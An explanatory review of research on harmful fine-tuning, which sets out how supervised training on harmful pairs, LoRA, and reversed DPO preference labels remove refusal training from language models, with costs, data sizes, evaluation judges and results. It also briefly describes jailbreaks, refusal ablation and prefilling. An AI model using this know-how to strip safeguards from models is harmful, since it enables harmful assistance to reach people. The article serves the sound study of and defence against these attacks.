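# Gradient-based attacks that remove safety training from language models

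## What does it mean to train the safety out of a language model?

A language model is a program that continues text. Before releasing one, a company usually trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. The refusals come from the same learned numbers that let the model write a letter or solve an equation, not from a rule in the program's code, so anyone who can keep adjusting those numbers can remove the refusals. Harmful fine-tuning is researchers' term for any further training that weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests, whether deliberately or by accident. The attacks are gradient-based because they adjust the numbers using the gradient, a quantity from calculus that guides nearly all training of language models.

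### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

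Training moves the weights until the probabilities suit some collection of examples. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the usual objective for a set of pairs, each a request x and a wanted answer y. The trainer looks for the weights θ that make the sum of

log P_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

as large as possible over all tokens of all the answers, where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. With a minus sign in front, the sum becomes a loss L, which is small when the model finds the wanted answers likely. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the loss. At 90% it adds about 0.1. The gradient ∇L records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, so the trainer moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

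θ ← θ − η∇L

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The trainer then takes more examples and steps again.

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first, general training, uses tens of trillions of tokens of text for today's leading models. The resulting model knows a great deal, including harmful things, and does not reliably refuse harmful requests. The second stage, alignment, uses far less data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) list its common methods in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give the example answers it is trained on, including refusals of harmful questions. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred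 answer relative to the rejected one. The aligned model helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones.

An attacker removes safety training with the same gradient descent step that the developer used to add it, θ ← θ − η∇L, but changes the data, the objective or the reward. The attacker's training examples can pair harmful questions with answers instead of refusals. In reversed preference training, the attacker marks the harmful answer as preferred, and in harmful reinforcement learning, the attacker rewards compliance with harmful requests.

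A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of a model as it stands. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) formally distinguishes jailbreaks as attacks that search over inputs while the weights stay fixed. Some jailbreaks also use gradients. Greedy coordinate gradient, a well-known method, attaches a string of tokens to the request and keeps swapping them, guided by the gradient, until a compliant answer becomes likely. Because the model itself doesn't change, a jailbreak has to accompany every request, whereas a model with altered weights may comply with a plainly worded one. Two alternatives to training take less compute: refusal ablation, an edit that removes the model's internal signal for refusal, and prefilling, which starts the model's answer with compliant words.

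### Why further training is cheap

Training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, since the computer must store a gradient and some running averages for each of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is simple enough for a small set of numbers to describe. They freeze each chosen weight matrix W₀ and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

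W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

In OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a square matrix 12,288 wide holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B at r = 4 hold 98,304 in total. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Because they adapted only two of the matrices in each layer, the file that stores the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

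LoRA seems to sacrifice very little quality on small jobs. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the AI company published in September 2025, found that LoRA, with suitable settings, learned as well as full training on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when the data held more information than the added weights could store, and poor settings could put it behind even on a small dataset. Each pass took slightly more than two thirds of the computation that full training needed, because the trainer skips most of the work of computing gradients for the frozen matrices.

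In reinforcement learning even r = 1 was enough. Thinking Machines argued that this is because a single score at the end of an answer carries about one bit of information, so a training run on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies about 320,000 bits. Even the smallest LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, has three million adjustable numbers.

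Those experiments trained models to follow instructions and do mathematics. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) directly compared LoRA with training all the weights as ways to remove refusals, using 21 open-weight models. On a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, models averaged 0.82 after harmful training of all the weights and 0.81 after LoRA, so an attacker who uses LoRA to save money can remove almost as much of the safety training.

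### Who holds the weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Hossain and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker who can inspect and alter every weight and internal activation, try many variants of an attack and keep the most damaging one. The developer can protect the model only before release. After that, it cannot filter the attacker's data, repair the model or recall the copies, so any protection has to be in the weights themselves. Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards last when someone changes its weights or activations.

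A company that offers fine-tuning as a service trains its model on a customer's data, keeps the weights and runs the finished model on its own servers. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, the customer controls only the data. The company can screen or modify the data, choose the training method and its settings, and decide what to deploy. It could also repeat the safety training after every job, but Huang and colleagues say companies usually don't, because alignment data is large, which would make the repeat expensive for each customer, and because it might damage the skill the customer paid for.

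People can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which covered both Meta's open Llama models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service, reported that training on harmless, commonly used datasets also weakens refusal, though less than harmful data does. In the TamperBench results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deliberate attacks reached an average of 0.85 on the scale from 0 to 1, and training on benign data reached 0.35. The figure for benign data probably overstates the damage an ordinary customer would cause, since the researchers searched for the settings that did the most harm.

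In a middle case, a customer uploads harmful examples that nobody noticed. Huang and colleagues report an experiment in which harmful examples were mixed into the training data for a simple task, judging whether film reviews are positive. As the harmful share grew, the model gave more harmful answers, but its accuracy on the reviews hardly changed, so such a customer might never find out.

A careless customer will not hide anything and would presumably welcome a safety check, while a deliberate attacker will look for data that passes it. A defence that works against accidents may therefore still fail against attacks, and testing it with benign data gives little evidence of how well it resists them.

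### Measuring harm, and what is left of the model

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers, as scored by a judge. The rate depends on the judge and on how many tries the attacker gets, so two attacks with the same rate can be very different.

Take the tries first. Many studies count a request as answered if any of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

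1 − (1 − p)^K

and for p = 1% it climbs to about 60% after 90 attempts, with no improvement in the attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this example, and they also tried the real thing. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 100 times each and with no jailbreak at all. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes. A stricter judge counted half.

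The crudest judges search for refusal phrases, and they can fail almost completely. In the same study, jailbreaks that translate the request into a rarely used language scored 96.0% by keyword and 2.7% under the stricter criteria. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

The stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their test has 313 forbidden requests, and a language model grades each answer on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

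score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The StrongREJECT score grades refusal as 0 or 1, and grades specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5 before rescaling them to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a nonsensical answer from a model that complies. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 5 for persuasiveness scores 0.875, the average of 0.75 and 1. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and the StrongREJECT score overstated it by about 0.01.

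Later audits differ on how far such judges can be trusted. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers, and StrongREJECT matched the labels in 89.5% and 93.0% of cases. The second figure is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because only 73 of the 330 answers in that set were real successes, so a judge that always reported failure would have scored 78%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its human raters found only 1,437 of 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful to be harmful (the paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear enough). On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than guessing.

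The audits' results differ mostly because they used different answers. Every answer in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had already got past one judge, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to grade. Many also came from attacks that generate up to 10,000 answers per request, and a judge that errs on one harmless answer in a hundred will wrongly flag about a hundred of those. A model with retrained weights typically gives a fluent answer to a plain request at the first attempt, which should be easier to grade. Some evidence for this comes from Souly and colleagues' human ratings, which covered four models, including Dolphin, whose makers had trained it to stop refusing.

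Small differences in score still deserve little weight. One version of StrongREJECT prompts a general model with the grading rules, and the other is a small model trained to imitate the first. Hossain and colleagues graded their deliberate attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both, and the average score was 0.85 with the first and 0.76 with the second.

A measure of harm also needs to be paired with a measure of capability retention, meaning how much of its general ability the model keeps, because careless training can severely damage that ability. When Hossain and colleagues picked the version of an attack with the highest StrongREJECT score and ignored everything else, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but had lost most of the ability that would have made its compliance dangerous.

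The StrongREJECT score grades the quality of answers, but it does not reliably show whether an attack has damaged the model's general ability. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a model can do well on them and still be useless for harder tasks. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the model's MMLU-Pro score drops by no more than a tenth of its original value. One exam is a rough but serviceable measure of general ability. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than a tenth, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by that much in 79 to 89% of cases.

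## How does ordinary fine-tuning remove refusal, and how little data does it take?

The most direct attack is supervised fine-tuning on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. It needs no special algorithm. In the first published experiments, from 2023, the teams that reported a count removed most refusals with 10 to 340 examples.

### The objective, and a dataset that is partly harmful

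*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* writes the attack as a search for a change Δθ to the aligned weights θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ_i −log p(a_i | u_i; θ + Δθ)

Here u_i is the request in training example i and a_i is the answer. (The original formula also includes the system prompt.) This simplified formula uses the standard cross-entropy loss for supervised fine-tuning. A shop that trains a model to write product descriptions minimises the same loss, but on different pairs of requests and answers.

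The loss gradient is largest where the model refuses most firmly. Suppose an aligned model, given a harmful request, assigns 98% probability to the first token of its usual refusal and 1% to the first token of the training answer. The model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the one in the training answer. This gives 0.98 for the refusal token and −0.99 for the compliant one, both close to the maximum size of 1, so a descent step strongly lowers the first score and raises the second. Once the compliant token's probability reaches 95%, the size of its derivative has fallen to 0.05.

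A customer's dataset may be harmful only in part. If a fraction p of the examples is harmful, the loss is a weighted average:

L_p(θ) = (1 − p) L_benign(θ) + p L_harmful(θ)

When a fraction p of the fine-tuning data is harmful, the gradient is a weighted average of the gradient on the harmful examples, with weight p, and the gradient on the rest, with weight 1 − p. At p = 5% the harmful examples have a small weight, but the other 95% of the data usually contains no refusals, so little in it counteracts their effect.

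The film-review experiment in the survey by Huang and colleagues comes from *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same authors. They took the version of Meta's Llama-2-7B that had no safety training, aligned it themselves, and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Most were film reviews, and a fraction p were harmful. They tested each model on 500 unseen harmful requests and used a trained classifier to judge the responses.

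| Harmful share of the data | Harmful answers | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 94.2% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 94.4% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 94.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 94.4% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 94.2% |

Harm rises steadily and accuracy stays within a point. But this model gave harmful answers to almost half the requests even after training on clean data, so its safety training was already weak. Meta's own aligned version of the model got the worst harm grade on 0.3% of requests in a different test. The table is good evidence that harm rises, but not of how much it would rise in a commercial product.

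A low harmful share gives little protection if the dataset is large. Huang, Hu and Liu also held the share at 5% and increased the dataset from 500 examples to 2,500, and harmful answers went from 49.6% to 61.4%. The largest dataset held 125 harmful examples, and it did slightly more damage than the 200 in the last row of the table. (It also meant more training steps, which probably accounts for some of the difference.)

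The survey also reports a measurement from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*. They trained an aligned Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone and tracked its loss on harmful examples from the training data and on others it never trained on. The loss fell on both sets. When they trained the model on film reviews alone, its loss on the harmful examples rose slightly.

Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the unseen set as well as on the training examples, so it must have changed something that both sets have in common. If the model had only memorised the training answers, the loss on the unseen set would have stayed flat or risen, because a stored answer doesn't help with a different question. As a hypothetical example, if the average loss per token drops from 2.0 to 1.5, the model assigns each token of an unseen answer about 1.65 times as much probability as before, on average.

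Both sets came from the same collection, so they might share only something shallow, such as a style of answering that the model could have picked up. But style alone would not explain why the share of harmful answers to new requests rose with training. A stricter test would use kinds of request that were absent from the training data, and one of the first experiments in the field had already done that.

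### The experiments of 2023

Four teams published the founding results between 4 October and 9 November 2023. In the first paper, *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight open-weight chat models from five organisations, using 100 question-and-answer pairs and about an hour of computing on one graphics processor (GPU). They tested the models on 200 questions from three categories that were not in the training data. Each model answered between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before the attack and at least 98% afterwards.

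Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The model answered 93.0% of the questions after training on 50 examples, 99.5% after 100, and all of them after 500. Meta had used roughly 100,000 examples to make the model safe. The training examples were all single exchanges in English, yet the attacked model answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each. These results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than a falling loss, because the training data included neither the subjects of the test questions nor any Chinese or French.

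*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* appeared a day later and used as few as ten examples. It measured the share of 330 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the worst of five grades. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team could access only through the company's fine-tuning service, that share rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8%. The share rose less for Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's aligned model. Ten examples, trained on for five gradient steps, took it from 0.3% to 50.0%. Fifty took it to 80.3%, and a hundred had no further effect. These figures probably understate how much refusal the models lost, because an answer can comply with a harmful request without getting the worst grade.

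Both teams had worked mostly with small models or with GPT-3.5, so it was unclear whether safety training would be harder to remove from a larger model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attacked the most capable open-weight model Meta had released. They used LoRA on a single GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the data. On their own test of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the attacked model refused 5 (0.6%). They counted the attacked model's refusals both by searching for refusal phrases and by having a person read the answers, and used the higher count. They did not report how many training examples they used, since they withheld the dataset and the exact method to make the attack harder to copy.

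After training the model, Lermen and colleagues also tested it on requests for copyrighted text, a category their training data had not covered. The model mostly complied with these too, and it refused 1.9% of all 886 requests.

As part of a testing effort with OpenAI, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used the company's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on 340 examples. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* reports that the share of test requests that got harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The test had only 59 requests, so this is a rise from 4 to 56. The second figure includes answers that helped while also advising against the act. Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating the attack would cost under $245, including about $63 for training, with most of the money going to writing the requests. When they used a tenth of the data,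 roughly 30 examples, the model still gave harmful answers to nearly every request, though more of the answers were only partly harmful.

The attacked GPT-4 was less compliant on 16 harder requests that were unlike the fine-tuning data. It answered 10 outright and refused the other 6 at first, answering them only after further conversation. So a few hundred examples did not quite remove all refusals, and near-perfect scores on test questions that resemble the fine-tuning data may hide some that remain.

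The price has since dropped. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 in 5 minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70-billion-weight version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The result fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model. Most users would pay even less, because one person can train the file and everyone else can download it.

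### Damage from harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* also reports results for the two models after training on ordinary data, including Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-grade answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama-2-7b-Chat's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. A third collection, of questions about images, raised Llama's share from 0% to 18.8%. These increases are between about a seventh and three tenths of those caused by training the same models on 100 harmful examples.

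Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety training more than others. In a 2024 study described in the survey by Huang and colleagues, He, Xia and Henderson searched benign datasets for the examples most similar to harmful ones, comparing either the gradients they produce or the model's internal representations of them. Training on the selected examples weakened safety significantly more than training on the whole dataset.

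Results for harmless data are hard to reconcile. In the *Booster* experiment, training on film reviews hardly changed the share of harmful answers. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), however, reports that benign datasets raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a scale with a maximum of 5. Ten openly harmful examples did about as much damage to GPT-3.5, measured on a similar scale. Whether a dataset looks harmful is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will weaken a model's safety training.

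Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that a training example's danger depends on how it changes the model's behaviour. A harmful training pair teaches the model to answer a request it would have refused. A harmless pair can do the same if the model wrongly refuses the request, perhaps because its wording resembles something dangerous. Training then suppresses refusal on harmless requests, and the suppression may carry over to harmful ones.

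Wang and colleagues added alarming words to harmless requests and kept the original harmless answers. They measured how often an aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the altered requests, then trained it on them and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it answered without a refusal phrase. With four words added at the end of each request, the model refused 94% of the altered requests before training and answered 5% of the harmful ones afterwards. With the same four words scattered through each request, it refused 91% of the altered requests before training and answered 69% of the harmful ones afterwards.

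Wang and colleagues' explanation is that when the words are in a fixed place, the model can learn to ignore whatever appears there and keep its general habit of refusing. When the words are scattered, no such rule works, and the easiest way to fit the answers is to refuse less. A single scattered word caused fewer initial refusals (33%) and little damage (11%). The damage therefore seems to require both many initial refusals to overcome and the absence of a simple surface feature that accounts for them. Each condition was run only once, so small differences mean little, but a gap between 5% and 69% is unlikely to be noise.

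For the main experiment they reworded whole requests to make the model more inclined to refuse, and again kept the harmless answers. An automatic content filter flagged none of the resulting examples. The table gives the average harmfulness of the trained models' answers to AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless data selected by He, Xia and Henderson's method | Reworded harmless data | Openly harmful data |
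|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 1.20 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 1.59 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Relative to ordinary harmless data, the reworded data produced 30% to 48% of the increase that openly harmful data did. On two other sets of harmful requests, the proportion was 37% to 62%. Ordinary harmless data had almost no effect here, although it came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, the collection that had visibly damaged the safety training of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 three years earlier. The two papers used different models, training methods and tests, so it is hard to say which difference explains the change.

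A more tightly controlled experiment supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues used 100 harmless examples to make four datasets that had identical answers and differed only in how strongly the wording of the requests invited refusal. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 after training on the original wording. Since the answers were the same, their content can't have caused the damage.

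Wang and colleagues also compared the weight changes, but this evidence is weaker. Across all the weights they examined, the changes from reworded data resembled those from openly harmful data only slightly more than the changes from ordinary data did (a cosine similarity of 0.14 against 0.11 for one harmful dataset, and 0.30 against 0.29 for another). The difference looks larger in the 5% of weights where reworded and ordinary data diverged most, but some contrast is expected there because they chose those weights for their divergence.

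The harm scores also show that this kind of damage is limited. Wang and colleagues raised the reworded share of a 1,000-example set from 10% to 100%. The proportion of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase rose from 11% to 94%, but average harmfulness rose only from 1.33 to 2.47 because many of the answers gave little or no harmful help. Most of the increase in both measures came after the reworded share passed 70%, a level that ordinary customers are unlikely to reach by accident.

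In most direct comparisons, deliberately training on harmful answers does far more damage than training on harmless data, with the GPT-4 result as the main exception. An attacker with an open-weight model has no reason to use harmless data. The effect of harmless data matters for fine-tuning services, where the company sees the data before training, and for customers who did not want to weaken the model at all.

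### What so little data can teach

Neither ten examples with five gradient steps nor a few hundred examples can teach a model the knowledge it needs to answer eleven categories of prohibited request. The entire fine-tuning set for GPT-4 was 87,743 tokens, about the length of a short novel, and the model afterwards answered questions on subjects the set did not cover. The model probably already had the knowledge and the ability to follow instructions from general training, and fine-tuning mainly changed whether it would use them on a harmful request. Researchers have several explanations for why refusal is so easy to remove.

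GPT-4 also does not seem to have learned what to say from the training answers. Zhan and colleagues generated those answers with a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training and was weaker than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had been learning their content, its performance should have fallen towards that of Llama 2. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 82.0% before the attack and 81.3% after it, while GPT-3.5 scored 69.0%. After the attack, GPT-4 also gave detailed answers on at least one subject where, according to Zhan and colleagues, open models of the time struggled.

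The open-weight models also kept their abilities. In the *Shadow Alignment* experiments, no model's average over six benchmarks fell by more than about a point, and some averages rose. Lermen and colleagues measured 62% on MMLU before the attack and 63% after. An attacker therefore doesn't have to supply any of the capability, and gets more from the same few examples when the model is more capable.

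None of this is evidence that the attack gives a model new abilities. We would expect benchmark scores to stay level if the training only removed refusal. The harm scores are also weak evidence of ability. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, GPT-4 graded how badly an answer broke Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and fluent instructions that would fail in practice can break them as badly as instructions that would work. If a model's general training had left out the technical knowledge of some field, the same hundred examples would probably make it comply with requests in that field but answer them incorrectly. To get correct answers, an attacker would need data that contains the missing knowledge, and probably far more than a hundred examples.

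## What happens when the attacker reverses the preferences used in alignment?

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the harmful answers it should give, while preference training pairs them with the refusals it should stop giving. In ordinary safety training, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes it, the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply. An attacker can swap the two labels without a new algorithm, and doesn't need to write the refusals because the aligned model produces them in response to harmful questions.

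### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who wanted the result of reinforcement learning without its cost and instability. They began with the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used. Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model gives the whole answer y to the request x, and let r(x, y) be a reward, a number that is higher for better answers. The trainer looks for the model π that makes

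E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible. E is the average over requests and over the model's own answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from that copy: it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The positive number β sets the price of moving.

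This problem has an exact solution. For a single request, rearranging the objective gives −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x), where

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Only the KL term depends on π, and it does least harm when π equals π*. So the best model takes the old probability of each answer, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward and rescales. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 98% of the time and complies 2% of the time, and the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. With β = 1 the best model complies about 5% of the time. With β = 0.1 it complies 99.8% of the time.

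Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. The model gives the probability that a judge prefers answer y_w (the winner) to answer y_l (the loser) as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x) term, so it cancels in the subtraction.

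What remains involves only probabilities that a computer can work out. Write π_θ for the model in training, put it in the place of π*, and take minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference. The DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(βm)

m = log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The log-ratio margin m measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The trainer averages L over all pairs and takes gradient steps as usual. The answers are fixed in advance, unlike in online reward-based training, where the model writes new ones as it learns.

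### Swapping the two answers

If the attacker swaps y_w and y_l, m changes sign and the loss becomes −log σ(−βm). Any change in the probabilities that lowers the original loss raises the new one.

Reversing the preferences also reverses the sign of the reward behind the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who prefers the refusal with probability σ(z) prefers the harmful answer with probability 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). A dataset with every label reversed is therefore what judges with the reward −r would have produced, and the best model for it is π_ref(y | x) exp(−r(x, y)/β), normalized over y.

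The effect of reversing the preferences depends on the reference model. Suppose a developer started from a base model (one with general training only) and perfectly optimised a safety reward r, which multiplied each answer's probability by exp(r/β). An attacker who starts from the aligned model and perfectly optimises −r with the same β multiplies each probability by exp(−r/β), which cancels the first factor and recovers the base model. A smaller β would make the model more harmful than the base model, and a larger one would leave some of the safety training in place. This calculation is only a guide, because real training is never perfect and a few hundred preference pairs don't determine the reward for every other request.

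### A worked example

This example uses β = 0.1. Before the first step, π_θ and π_ref are the same model, so m = 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, whichever answer is labeled as preferred. The table shows what happens to one pair as the margin grows.

| Margin m | Loss | Loss with the labels swapped | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.269 |
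| 20 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.119 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.018 |

A margin of 20 means that the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, has grown by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. If both answers have 100 tokens, making each token of the preferred answer only about 10.5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 9.5% less likely can produce this change.

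The last column comes from the gradient of the loss:

∇L = −β σ(−βm) [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

A descent step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight on each pair, σ(−βm), shrinks as the margin m grows. With β = 0.1, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.119 at a margin of 20, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

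Earlier safety training does not affect the starting value of this loss, because the loss measures only changes from the reference model, which already includes that training. A model that refuses almost everything and a model that never learned to refuse both start at 0.693. A developer repeating the safety training would also start there. The supervised loss, by contrast, starts higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the harmful answer.

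However, a low DPO loss does not guarantee a compliant model. Suppose the aligned model is e^40 times as likely to give a particular refusal as the harmful answer. A margin of 20 in the attacker's favour cuts the loss by more than four fifths and the gradient weight by more than three quarters, but the refusal is still e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as the harmful answer. The loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the two log-probabilities. If the log-probability of the harmful answer falls by 10 and that of the refusal by 30, the margin is again 20, yet the model has become less likely to give either answer.

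### Does reversal beat supervised training?

Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test in *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*. They attacked the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama2-Chat and the Chinese company Baichuan's Baichuan2-Chat. For both supervised training and reversed DPO, they used TDC 2023, a public dataset of 50 undesirable behaviours with 50 harmful responses to each. The supervised runs trained the models on those responses. The reversed DPO runs used the same responses as the preferred answers and the model's own refusals as the rejected ones. ChatGPT judged whether the trained models answered harmful requests. The table gives the share answered on AdvBench, which was not part of this training data, and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness.

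| Model | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, supervised | AdvBench, reversed DPO | MT-Bench, before | MT-Bench, supervised | MT-Bench, reversed DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 0.8% | 97.9% | 0.8% | 6.70 | 6.33 | 6.41 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B | 1.9% | 74.4% | 9.4% | 6.97 | 6.83 | 1.77 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | 3.7% | 71.7% | 80.4% | 5.76 | 5.51 | 4.91 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 13B | 4.0% | 75.8% | 58.9% | 6.68 | 3.60 | 2.96 |

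Reversed DPO did better on one model out of four, Baichuan2-Chat 7B, where it led on all four sets of test requests but reduced helpfulness more. It had no effect on the smaller Llama2-Chat and mostly broke the larger one. The share of requests the larger model answered on another test set, HarmfulQA, fell from 29% to 9%, but its MT-Bench score of 1.77 shows that the drop came from damage rather than safety. In one of the sample answers printed by Yi and colleagues, the 13-billion-weight Baichuan model responds to a request after reversed DPO with the single word "pure".

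They suggest that Llama2-Chat resisted because the β that suited it was larger, which kept it closer to the reference model. That agrees with the theory, but they found the β settings by search and don't know why Llama2-Chat needed a larger one. Their measurements also show that Baichuan2-Chat 7B assigned the harmful responses a much higher probability than the other three models did, so it probably had a smaller gap to close before harmful answers overtook refusals. This may explain some of the difference between models but not all of it, because Baichuan2-Chat 13B assigned them a far lower probability and still went from 4% to 59%.

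The Llama2-Chat models were also harder to damage in other ways. Training on 1,000 harmless examples raised the AdvBench share from 0.8% to 1.5% for the smaller Llama2-Chat model, compared with 4% to 32% for the smaller Baichuan model. But neither family withstood supervised training on harmful answers, so whatever protected Llama2-Chat from reversed preferences did not protect it from all attacks.

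Yi and colleagues also ran the supervised attack on the base version of Llama 2 7B. Before the attack, the base model answered 38% of the AdvBench requests and scored 2.38 on MT-Bench. Many of its failures came from not following instructions at all. After the attack, it answered 81% and scored 3.11, while the attacked chat model answered 98% and scored 6.33. Alignment had taught the chat model to be a useful assistant as well as to refuse, so an attacker who reversed it exactly would lose the usefulness they want to keep.

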